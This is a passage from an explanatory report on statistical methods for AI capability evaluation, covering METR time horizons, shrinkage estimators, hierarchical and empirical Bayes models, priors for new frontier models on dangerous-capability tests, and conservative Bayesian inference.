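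A few tasks can affect the result more than the choice of estimator does. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR checked whether models did better on the public tasks, as they might if they had seen them in training. Without those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a benchmark of long machine-learning tasks, five of which are in the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can influence the result.

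Errors in task length flatten the curve's slope, much as the penalty did, because they blur the relationship between length and success. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true time, and that 80% of experts' guesses fall between a quarter and four times the true time. Many of the tasks recorded as longest are also likely to have lengths that are too high by chance.

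To estimate the effect, METR used a method called SIMEX. It added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed as the noise grew, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36% when the model had its own slope but by only 6% when it had the shared slope. The two corrected estimates were close, at 7 hours 38 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, which is some evidence for the shared slope, although the extrapolation is very uncertain. In the simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

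In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it sets task lengths. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, the task probably takes longer than five hours. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which more than offset the decrease from removing the penalty. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, the time the longest horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

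AI models tend to find the same tasks hard, so a different choice of tasks would raise or lower many models' horizons together, and some of this sampling error cancels when evaluators compare two models. The penalty instead moved the estimates for strong and weak models in opposite directions, which exaggerated the gap between them and made progress look slightly faster than it was.

### The range of the task suite

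The choice of estimator matters most at the end of the suite, which the strongest models have already reached. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times (METR, 2026), so that part of the curve depends largely on experts' guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Neither the ML nor the MAP estimate from the 1.1 suite would be a sound basis for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold of 20 or 40 hours.

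METR has since added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

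The longer tasks add data at lengths where strong models begin to fail, which should make the horizon less sensitive to a prior on the slope. But Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If they are about as accurate as the experts' guesses in the old suite, one in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

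## Do shrunken estimates come closer to the truth?

METR's curves predicted left-out results better when every AI model had the same slope than when each had its own. Pulling estimates towards a group can therefore make them more accurate, and statisticians have understood why since the 1950s. But the improvement is an average over many cases, and estimates can get worse for the strongest models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

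### Bias and variance

Statisticians usually measure accuracy by the **mean squared error**, the average of (estimate − truth)² over many repetitions of the same test. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the estimate's long-run average and the truth. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next. The raw success rate k/n has no bias, so its mean squared error is just its variance:

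θ(1 − θ)/n

A prior makes the estimate vary less but adds bias. Wu and colleagues give the mean squared error of the posterior mean under a Beta(a, b) prior as

[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²]/(n + a + b)²

The variance is smaller than before because the denominator is (n + a + b)² instead of n². The bias is zero when θ equals the prior mean, and its size grows in proportion to the distance between them. Replacing a with a − 1 and b with b − 1 gives the error of the MAP estimate.

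With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is at least as accurate as the raw rate when θ(1 − θ) ≥ n/(8n + 4). For ten attempts, this condition holds when the true success rate is between 0.14 and 0.86. With the sceptical Beta(1, 9) prior and the same number of attempts, the posterior mean is more accurate than the raw rate from 0.02 to 0.36, and the MAP estimate is more accurate below 0.26. The next table gives the root mean squared error, roughly the size of a typical error, for ten attempts.

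| True success rate | ML | Posterior mean, uniform prior | MAP, Beta(1, 9) | Posterior mean, Beta(1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.132 | 0.239 | 0.215 |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.362 | 0.356 |

The sceptical prior improves estimates for models about as weak as the prior implies, but makes them much worse for strong models. For a model that really passes half the time, the MAP estimate would average 0.28. If true success rates across models followed the Beta(1, 9) distribution, the posterior mean would still have half the average squared error of the raw rate, because only about 2% of models would have a true rate above 0.36.

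### Borrowing from a group

A prior normally has to be roughly right to help. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that this isn't so when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, and in 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple formula. Suppose there are p independent measurements, each with normally distributed noise of variance σ². The James–Stein estimate multiplies every measurement by

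1 − (p − 2)σ²/S

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. If p is at least 3, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The formula above shrinks towards zero, but any other fixed value would do. One can also shrink towards the average of the measurements, in which case p − 3 replaces p − 2 and the result needs at least four quantities.

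The guarantee covers only the total error, so the error for an individual quantity can increase. Suppose an evaluator measures ten models with a noise variance of 1, and nine of them have a true ability of 0 while the tenth has an ability of 5. Shrinking towards zero improves the estimates for the nine weak models and reduces the expected total squared error from 10 to about 8. But the estimate for the strong model, which is the one an evaluator would worry about, falls to about 3.8 on average, and its expected squared error rises from 1 to about 2.7.

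Efron and Morris (1977), in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, tested the method on baseball. A batting average is a success rate, the share of a player's turns at bat that produce a hit. They used the averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. The formula moved each player's estimate toward the group average of 0.265, keeping 21% of the original distance. Roberto Clemente's early average was 0.400, his shrunken estimate was 0.294, and he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. Compared with using the early averages as predictions, shrinkage reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.5, from 0.077 to 0.022, and was closer for 16 of the 18 players.

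Shrinkage worked so well here because most of the early differences between players were luck. Their averages had a standard deviation of 0.070, and chance alone would have produced about 0.066 if all 18 players had been equally good.

Empirical Bayes methods use the same comparison to estimate a prior from the group itself. The shrinkage factor B = τ²/(τ² + σ²) depends on τ², the variance of the true values, which nobody observes. The observed values vary because of both real differences and noise, so subtracting the noise variance σ² from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes this split for AI agents.

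In the first section's invented family of tasks, a model's true success rates have a variance of 0.09 across tasks. With ten attempts per task, noise adds 0.016, so the observed rates have a variance of about 0.106. An evaluator who subtracts the noise variance recovers the 0.09 and keeps 85% of each task's observed distance from the average. With only two attempts per task, noise adds 0.08, and the evaluator should keep about 53%.

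A hierarchical model does this in one step, estimating the group's average, its spread and the individual values. Statisticians call this partial pooling. A tutorial for Stan contrasts it with complete pooling, which treats the items as identical, and no pooling, which treats them as unrelated. Both extremes fix the amount of shrinkage in advance, while partial pooling estimates from the data how similar the items are.

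### Tests on language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran a test much like the baseball one, estimating a language model's accuracy on a narrow topic from few questions. They used four small open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each benchmark had at least 40 groups, where a group was one model's answers on one topic. For each benchmark, they drew a sample with as few as about ten questions on the smaller topics, estimated the accuracy for every group, and compared the estimates with the scores on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times.

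Their empirical Bayes estimate was a weighted average of the raw score on the topic and a prediction from a regression fitted to all the topics. The raw score got more weight the less noisy it was and the worse the regression fitted. On average, the estimate's mean squared error was 30% lower than for raw scores and 20% lower than for the regression alone. The 30% reduction makes a typical error about a sixth smaller. The 95% intervals were also 20% narrower than for raw scores. They contained the true value somewhat less than 95% of the time, but for most of them the rate was still at least 90%.

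The gain came from pooling across topics, since the evaluators had no outside belief about any model. The regression relied mainly on which model was answering and how confident it was, and hardly at all on the topic's content, so it effectively pulled each topic's score towards the model's general level. Analysing one model at a time worked almost as well, so an evaluator with a single new model and many small sets of tasks could benefit too.

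Fogliato and colleagues also tested shrinkage on three benchmarks where models write their own answers. Compared with raw scores, shrinkage cut the mean squared error by 55% on SQuAD2.0 and 21% on TriviaQA, but raised it by 60% on BIG-bench. Topics in BIG-bench tend to have many questions, so the raw scores were already accurate, with a typical error of about three percentage points.

The choice of prior strongly affected the estimates in an earlier experiment on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) built priors from the classifiers' own confidence on unlabelled examples. For estimates of how often a classifier confuses one category with another, these priors often reduced the error by orders of magnitude compared with a uniform prior, even though most of the classifiers were badly calibrated. Part of that gap is probably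 because most confusion rates are close to zero, which makes a uniform prior a poor fit. In the table above, the uniform prior also does worst at a true rate of 0.02.

AISI recommends hierarchical models for the kind of testing it does, but its published examples don't show that the estimates are closer to the truth. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, introduced the institute's software and applied it to three sets of results. One set came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning, with an overall figure halfway between them. Pooling all the questions would give about 0.78, because there are over five times as many reasoning questions. But averaging the two raw scores, without a prior, would also give the halfway figure.

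Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional error bars make evaluators overconfident, and they emphasize that their own intervals are wider. But they compare 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error, which cover only about 68%. For coding, their interval runs from 0.44 to 0.49, and an ordinary 95% interval for the same number of questions would run from 0.44 to 0.50. The two are similar because there are over a thousand coding questions, which leaves a hierarchical model little to improve.

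Their third example is closer to a test of dangerous capabilities. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, typically ten times per task. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared beta distribution, fitted the results better than one that didn't. But the comparison included only Bayesian models, so it doesn't show whether any of them beat the raw score.

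*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the same software to compare hierarchical models with three simpler methods. As the amount of data varied, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps a model changed only a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that ignored the data would never change at all.

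The US standards agency NIST tested similar statistical models on real and simulated benchmark data. When the models were well specified, they gave about the same estimates of accuracy as simpler methods but estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. The theory predicts this for a large benchmark, because shrinkage has little effect on a score that is already precise.

A prior can change every estimate without changing how the models rank. Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on each question of four mathematics contests, and measured how many trials it took for a ranking to settle into the order given by all 80. Their Bayesian score took about 44 trials on average for one contest and 27 for another, while the best version of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, took about 70 and 49. But with equal numbers of trials, a uniform prior leaves the ranking by average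 score unchanged, so the faster convergence came from replacing pass@k with an average. The Bayesian method added only the intervals, which show when two models are too close to separate.

Hariri and colleagues found that an informative prior helped in a simulation. They invented eight models with known success rates on 30 questions, changed each model slightly to imitate an update, and used results from the old versions as a prior for the new ones. The order of the models changed in about 86% of 50,000 simulated updates, but the prior still made the rankings more accurate when the new versions had only a few trials. Priors worth between one and 16 old trials per question all helped at first. As new trials accumulated, a uniform prior came to produce rankings as accurate as those from the smaller priors and more accurate than those from the largest. The simulated updates were small, which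 favours a prior based on the old version.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a uniform prior helps in practice. Their software agent attempted 40 finance tasks with each of two language models, using either posterior estimates or raw success rates to choose how to revise its instructions. On their own platform, the agent solved 28 tasks with each model when it used posterior estimates, compared with 15 and 18 when it used raw rates. On another platform, both methods solved 21 tasks with one model, while posterior estimates solved 26 and raw rates 23 with the other. The large gap on the first platform is hard to interpret because many of the runs with raw rates stopped before producing a valid answer.

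Pooling across tasks may matter most for pass@k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the standard estimator needs at least k attempts at each task, so ten attempts can't give a direct estimate of pass@100.

The same paper therefore uses extrapolation and predictive modelling for larger k. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, estimate how success rates vary across all the tasks in a benchmark and use that distribution as the prior for each task. They tested the method on three sets of programming problems, and the gain comes from pooling data across tasks.

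The estimate can depend heavily on the shape of the fitted prior. If a model fails a task ten times, the raw success rate gives a pass@100 of zero, while a Beta(1, 9) prior gives 0.84. If the evaluator instead assumes that half of all tasks are impossible for the model and the rest follow the Beta(1, 9) distribution, the estimate falls to 0.27. Verine and colleagues found that allowing for a group of near-impossible tasks was particularly informative on one of their benchmarks.

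### Too few models above the threshold

Shrinkage lowers the average error but can leave too few models above a threshold, as the earlier example of 100 models showed. This happens because, when the prior is right, the posterior means vary less than the true values. The variance of the true values then equals the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance.

The effect grows as the threshold rises. Suppose true abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the noise also has a variance of 1, and the threshold is 1.5. Then 6.7% of models are truly above the threshold. The raw scores have a variance of 2, so 14.4% of them are above the threshold. Shrinkage halves every score, so a model needs a raw score of 3 to be flagged. This reduces the variance to 0.5 and leaves only 1.7% of the scores above the threshold.

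The next table shows what this would mean for 1,000 models. Its last row uses the milder correction mentioned earlier, which gives the estimates the same spread as the true values.

| Estimate | Mean squared error | Models flagged | Correctly flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.00 | 144 | 44 | 23 |
| Posterior mean | 0.50 | 17 | 11 | 56 |
| Estimate with matched spread | 0.59 | 67 | 29 | 38 |

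The posterior mean has the lowest error but misses 56 of the 67 dangerous models, more than any other estimate. The raw score misses only 23 but produces 100 false alarms.

The baseball data show the same pattern. Six of the 18 players hit above 0.300 in their first 45 at-bats, and three did so over the rest of the season. None of the shrunken estimates was above 0.300. But two of the three players who later passed that mark, George Scott and Thurman Munson, had started with 0.222 and 0.178, so no rescaling of the early averages could have identified them.

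Thomas Louis proposed a remedy in 1984. His method looks for the estimates with the lowest expected squared error among those whose average and variance match what the posterior implies for the true values. In practice, it takes the posterior means and stretches their distances from the group average by a factor of

√(1 + V/M)

where V is the average posterior variance and M is the variance of the posterior means. In the example, both are 0.5, so the factor is √2. The stretched estimates keep 71% of each raw score's distance from the average, where the posterior means keep 50%. These are the estimates in the last row of the table. Their squared error is 17% higher than that of the posterior means but 41% lower than that of the raw scores.

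Matching the average and variance isn't enough when the true values have an unusual distribution, such as one with two separate peaks. Shen and Louis (1998) proposed "triple-goal" estimates, which aim to estimate the individual values, their ranking and their overall distribution well. They first estimate the distribution of true values by averaging, at each possible ability level, the units' posterior probabilities of lying below it. They then order the units by expected rank and assign them values from that distribution in the same order, so the top-ranked unit gets the highest value.

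Both remedies correct the number of models above the threshold, but they don't let an evaluator identify those models with confidence. In the table, 38 of the 67 models that the stretched estimates flag are false alarms. The remedies also require a group of models. An evaluator who cares only about the squared error for one model has no reason to stretch its estimate.

### Luck in the top score

The best argument for shrinkage is that the highest raw score in a group is usually too high. Suppose 20 models each attempt a task ten times, and every one has a true success rate of 0.3. The top scorer will pass 5.8 times on average, and in 62% of tests at least one model will pass six or more times. An evaluator who looked only at the top scorer would estimate its success rate at about twice the true value.

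The raw rate is unbiased for a model chosen before the test, but biased for one chosen because of its score. In the baseball data, the six players who started above 0.300 averaged 0.348 early in the season. They averaged 0.281 over the rest of the season, and the shrunken estimates had predicted 0.283.

Stretching the estimates brings some of this inflation back. For 100 models from the normal example, with a true variance and a noise variance of 1, the highest raw score averages about 3.5, and the model that gets it has an average true ability of about 1.8. The posterior mean for that model also averages about 1.8. Louis's method gives about 2.5, which is right for the highest true ability in the group but too high for the model with the top score, because the most capable model is often a different one.

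An evaluator estimating how many models have crossed a threshold should therefore not count the posterior means above it. An evaluator judging the top scorer should correct its raw score for luck, but the correction is accurate only if that model belongs to the group that supplied the prior. If a new frontier model is a real advance on that group, shrinkage will remove part of the advance from the estimate as if it were luck.

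## Where can a prior for a new model come from?

A prior corrects for luck only if it describes the model under test, and the evaluator must choose it before that model produces any results. One option is to assume almost nothing about the model's capability. Otherwise, the evaluator can draw on the model's scores on other benchmarks, earlier models' results on the same test, the trend over release dates, or expert judgement. Using any of these sources assumes that the past is some guide to the new model.

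### Weak priors

A uniform prior is still an assumption. It gives a new model a 50% chance of finishing The Last Ones on its first attempt, which was very high when no model had ever finished. But the prior has so little weight that ten attempts mostly override it.

Ergun and colleagues tested how much weight to give a prior. For each of 79 pairs of an AI system and a benchmark, they revealed between 0 and 31 outcomes and used the posterior mean to predict outcomes on other questions. The prior mean came from public results. It was the same model's average on other benchmarks if there was enough data, and the average over all models otherwise. They scored predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25.

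The weight in the next table is a + b, the number of trials the prior counts for in the posterior mean.

| Prior mean | Weight | Average error over all stages | Error after 31 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public results | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.174 |
| From public results | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| From public results | 8 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| From public results | 32 | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
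| Fixed at 0.1 | 2 | 0.242 | 0.175 |

Of the weights tried with the public means, 2 did best and 32 did clearly worse. After 31 outcomes, a prior with a weight of 2 supplies only 6% of the estimate, while one with a weight of 32 still supplies 51%. A weight of 32 around a mean of 0.5 also implies that true success rates rarely differ from the mean by more than 0.17, but the real rates evidently varied much more.

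Before any outcomes were available, the mean from public results scored 0.253, slightly worse than always guessing 0.5. But this was a weak test of informative priors, because 46 of the 79 pairs used the average over all models, about 0.51. The experiment is good evidence against giving a generic average much weight, but weaker evidence about a prior built from closely related results.

### Scores on other benchmarks

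An evaluator who already has some scores for the new model can use them to predict others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks the models had in common. Their software, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores from these two factors and an estimated general level for each model and each benchmark.

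They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, each time using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 percentage points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from counting each revealed score as a perfect prediction. If a model has 21 known scores and ten are revealed, nearly half of its errors are automatically zero.

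Even the median error after one score, 9.2 points, is small enough to justify a fairly strong prior. If errors are roughly normal, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points. For a model with a success rate near one half, a Beta prior with that standard deviation has a weight of about 12 trials, six times the best weight in the experiment by Ergun and colleagues.

The choice of older models also matters. Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed models with very similar score profiles, and when they predicted the newest models from the oldest third instead of the middle third. Removing other models from the same developer made no clear difference. Recent models with similar abilities are therefore probably a better group to shrink towards than models from the same developer.

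A prior of this kind suits a benchmark with many questions better than a cyber range. BenchPress predicts published scores, which can shift by more than five points just from using different test software. A model's general level also doesn't directly determine its chance of completing all 32 steps of a network attack in one attempt.

### Earlier models on the same test

Earlier results on The Last Ones would have been misleading, even though they look more relevant. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had tested six models on the range with the full budget of 100 million tokens, making ten attempts each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and five each with four older models. All 40 attempts failed. If the evaluator starts from a uniform prior and counts all 40 failures as evidence about the next model, the prior for Mythos Preview is Beta(1, 41).

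The next table shows what happens to its 3 passes in 10 when the evaluator counts some or all of the earlier failures.

| Earlier failures counted | MAP estimate | Posterior mean | Chance of 3 or more passes, according to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 42% |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.6% |

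If the evaluator counts more than five of the 40 failures, the MAP estimate falls below a threshold of 0.2. If the evaluator counted all 40 and the model kept passing 30% of its attempts, the estimate would stay below the threshold until attempt 80.

Pooling assumes that the models are **exchangeable**, meaning that before seeing any results the evaluator has no reason to expect one of them to do better than another. This is false for a new frontier model, because its developer built it to outperform the earlier ones. The evaluator therefore knows in advance that the prior is too low, which biases the assessment of a dangerous capability toward leniency.

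Some of the discount comes from treating the 40 attempts as independent. Repeated runs by one model tend to have the same outcome, so the evidence about a seventh model is closer to six trials than to 40. Counting six failures gives a MAP estimate of 0.19, which is still slightly below the threshold. The evaluator also has to leave out results that aren't comparable, such as the roughly 55 further attempts that AISI stopped at 10 million tokens, too few for any model it has tested to finish.

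Pass counts also don't show how close the earlier models had come to finishing. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues describe how the range groups its steps into nine milestones and gives credit for partial progress. A prior for the number of steps would have reflected the models' progress toward the end of the chain, even though the earlier models' pass counts were all zero.

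The same weakness appears on ordinary benchmarks. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from its answers to 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. When the old and new models were drawn at random from the same pool, a simple regression on the old models' results cut the average error by 37% compared with the raw score on the 50 questions. When weaker models were used to predict the strongest ones, none of the established methods consistently beat the raw score. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* got much the same result.

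The tests in that 2026 paper covered only the top 30% of models, and the plain average score on a random sample of questions beat all but one of the methods that relied on the weaker models.

The exception in both cases uses old models' results without assuming that the new model performs at their general level. Suppose a new model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% right. From the old models' results, the method predicts that it would get 55% of those 50 questions right and 50% of the rest. The sample was apparently about five points too easy, so the method lowers the estimate to about 55%. If the new model is much stronger than the old ones, both predictions will be too low, but most of that error cancels when the method takes the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues found that the method was more accurate than the raw score even for the strongest models, though the gains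 were modest. It can't help with ten attempts at a single task, because there is no sample of questions to correct.

A prior can fail even when the new model is no stronger than earlier ones. *ProEval* (2026) describes a system that learns a prior from earlier models' answers, and reports that this is difficult for models whose pattern of results differs from the rest.

### Trends over release dates

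A trend prior allows for progress. The evaluator fits a line to the logarithm of the best models' time horizons, extends it to the new model's release date, and centres the prior on the predicted value. This prior assumes that progress continues at the same pace, rather than that the new model resembles the old ones.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its narrow cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 minutes, AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a model released six months later, the slower trend predicts 27 minutes and the faster one 39 minutes. Even on the faster trend, the horizon would take almost two years to reach eight hours.

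Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, with near-perfect results on the tasks of eight hours or more. A prior centred on either trend would have lowered their capability estimates, though by less than a prior centred on the average of earlier models.

The spread of a trend prior should come from how badly earlier forecasts missed. Leaving out one past model at a time shows how much the fit depends on that model, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the line. The faster trend had looked reliable because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out, and AISI got 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. AISI warns that its own curve is not a prediction.

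Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) take a similar position on self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Developers can extrapolate how often human drivers have to take over from the software, and the result is useful for planning, but Zhao and colleagues argue against using it to decide whether a car is safe.

### Expert judgement

Engineers have long had to estimate the reliability of a redesigned system from records of the old one. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the more old data they have, the longer the estimate takes to reach the new system's true failure rate. It recommends modelling the expected change directly, which only experts can judge. For The Last Ones, an evaluator would ask experts how likely it is that the new model can do something no earlier model could, instead of deciding how many old failures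 to count.

Some researchers now ask language models, instead of human experts, for priors. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked two models to estimate the effects of variables in small statistical problems, such as predicting house prices, and to give their uncertainty. The two models made nearly the same errors (correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), so averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. An evaluator who treated the 20 answers as independent would be far too confident. Of 18 further problems, the language model's prior helped on six and hurt on four.

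Both studies that used language models in this way found that the models relied on names. When Zou and Liu removed the names of the variables, the models mostly gave priors centred at or near zero. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict benchmark scores from those of similar models, and its median error rose from 3.5 to 4.7 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks. A language model would probably do worse with an unreleased frontier model, which has no public reputation to draw on.

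### Priors that give way to surprising results

An evaluator can use an informative prior that loses influence when the results contradict it. A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t distribution, gives more probability to extreme values than a normal prior does, and its pull on the estimate eventually weakens as the estimate moves away from the prior mean. A normal prior's pull grows in proportion to that distance.

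Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a scale of 1, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1. For a score of 1, a normal prior gives a MAP estimate of 0.5, and a t prior with three degrees of freedom gives 0.44. For a score of 5, the normal prior gives 2.5 and the t prior gives 4.2. The t prior shrinks ordinary scores about as much as the normal prior does, but it shrinks exceptional scores much less.

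For pass counts, a mixture of two priors has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% probability that the new model is like the six that failed, with a Beta(1, 41) prior, and a 10% probability that it is a real advance, with a uniform prior. Three passes in ten attempts are about 18 times as probable under the uniform prior, so the probability of an advance rises from 10% to 67%. The posterior mean is 0.25, compared with 0.08 under the Beta(1, 41) prior alone, which counts all 40 earlier failures in full. If the new model had failed all ten attempts, the posterior mean under the mixture would be 0.02, so the earlier failures still lower the estimate when the new results are consistent with them.

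The MAP estimate doesn't benefit from this. The posterior has two peaks: a low, broad one near 0.30 and a tall, narrow one near 0.06. The MAP estimate is at the taller peak, 0.06, even though the evaluator now thinks the model is probably an advance. It would jump to about 0.30 only if the evaluator's prior probability of an advance had been at least 19%. Anyone who uses a mixture prior should therefore report the posterior mean or the whole distribution.

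An evaluator can also check whether the prior conflicts with the data by calculating how surprising the results are under the prior, as in the last column of the earlier table. With all 40 failures counted, the prior gives three or more passes a probability of 0.6%, a clear warning that it doesn't fit the new model. But ten attempts can't reveal a milder conflict. With ten failures counted, the probability is 9%, which passes a conventional 5% check even though the prior halves the MAP estimate from 0.30 to 0.15.

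Zou and Liu compared a strict check, which either accepts or rejects a language model's prior, with a mixture that adjusts the prior's weight to fit the evidence. The strict check accepted a harmful prior. The mixture was safer, and its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best alternative on the additional problems.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

All of these priors specify a probability for every possible success rate, which is more than an evaluator usually knows. Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars have the same difficulty. They need to show that failures are extremely rare but have few or no failures to learn from, and the details of the prior can decide the result. Some of them use **conservative Bayesian inference**, stating only the parts of a prior that they can defend and then using the least favourable prior consistent with those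 statements. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version.

To apply this to a dangerous capability with a threshold of 0.2, suppose an evaluator can defend giving a new model's success rate θ a 50% chance of being at most 0.05, a 30% chance of being between 0.05 and 0.2, and a 20% chance of being above 0.2. Many priors fit these probabilities. The evaluator wants to know the lowest probability that θ is at or below the threshold, after ten attempts, under any of these priors.

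The least favourable prior concentrates each share of probability at a single point. Below the threshold, it uses the value in each range that explains the results worst. Above the threshold, it uses the value that explains them best. After ten failures, it puts the 50% at 0.05, the 30% at 0.2 and the 20% just above 0.2. The probability that the model is at or below the threshold is then

(0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰)/(0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) = 0.94

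The next table compares this with a prior that fits the same three statements but spreads the probability evenly within each range.

| Passes in 10 attempts | Probability that θ is at most 0.2, even spread | Same probability, least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 94% |
| 1 | 96% | 60% |
| 2 | 85% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 6% |

After ten failures, both priors support the claim that the model is below the threshold. After three passes, the claim is still more likely than not under the even spread, but has almost no support under the least favourable prior. This difference comes entirely from details of the prior that the evaluator never justified.

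One pass has a large effect because the least favourable prior then places the first 50% of its probability at θ = 0, which the pass rules out. If the evaluator had stated only that θ had an 80% chance of being at most 0.2, a single pass would reduce the guaranteed probability to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a similar result for software that has failed at least once. Unless the assessor states probabilities for at least three ranges, no number of later successes can support any claim about future reliability.

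This caution requires many more trials. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 tasks without a failure, and with the least favourable priors, between about 39,000 and 47,000. AI evaluators who run ten attempts could rarely meet such a requirement, though they usually care about success rates of several per cent or more, not one in many thousands.

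The method can also require less testing than a classical analysis if the assessor starts with strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. A classical calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

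No single prior is the least favourable for every question. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another can give a result that is too optimistic. An AI evaluator could make a simpler version of this mistake by choosing a sceptical prior because it sounds cautious, even though such a prior makes it easier to conclude that a model is safe.

Conservative inference also lets an assessor reuse results from an older version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident and the developer then updates its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir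 and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand test scenarios without a failure in winter count as about 120 in summer.

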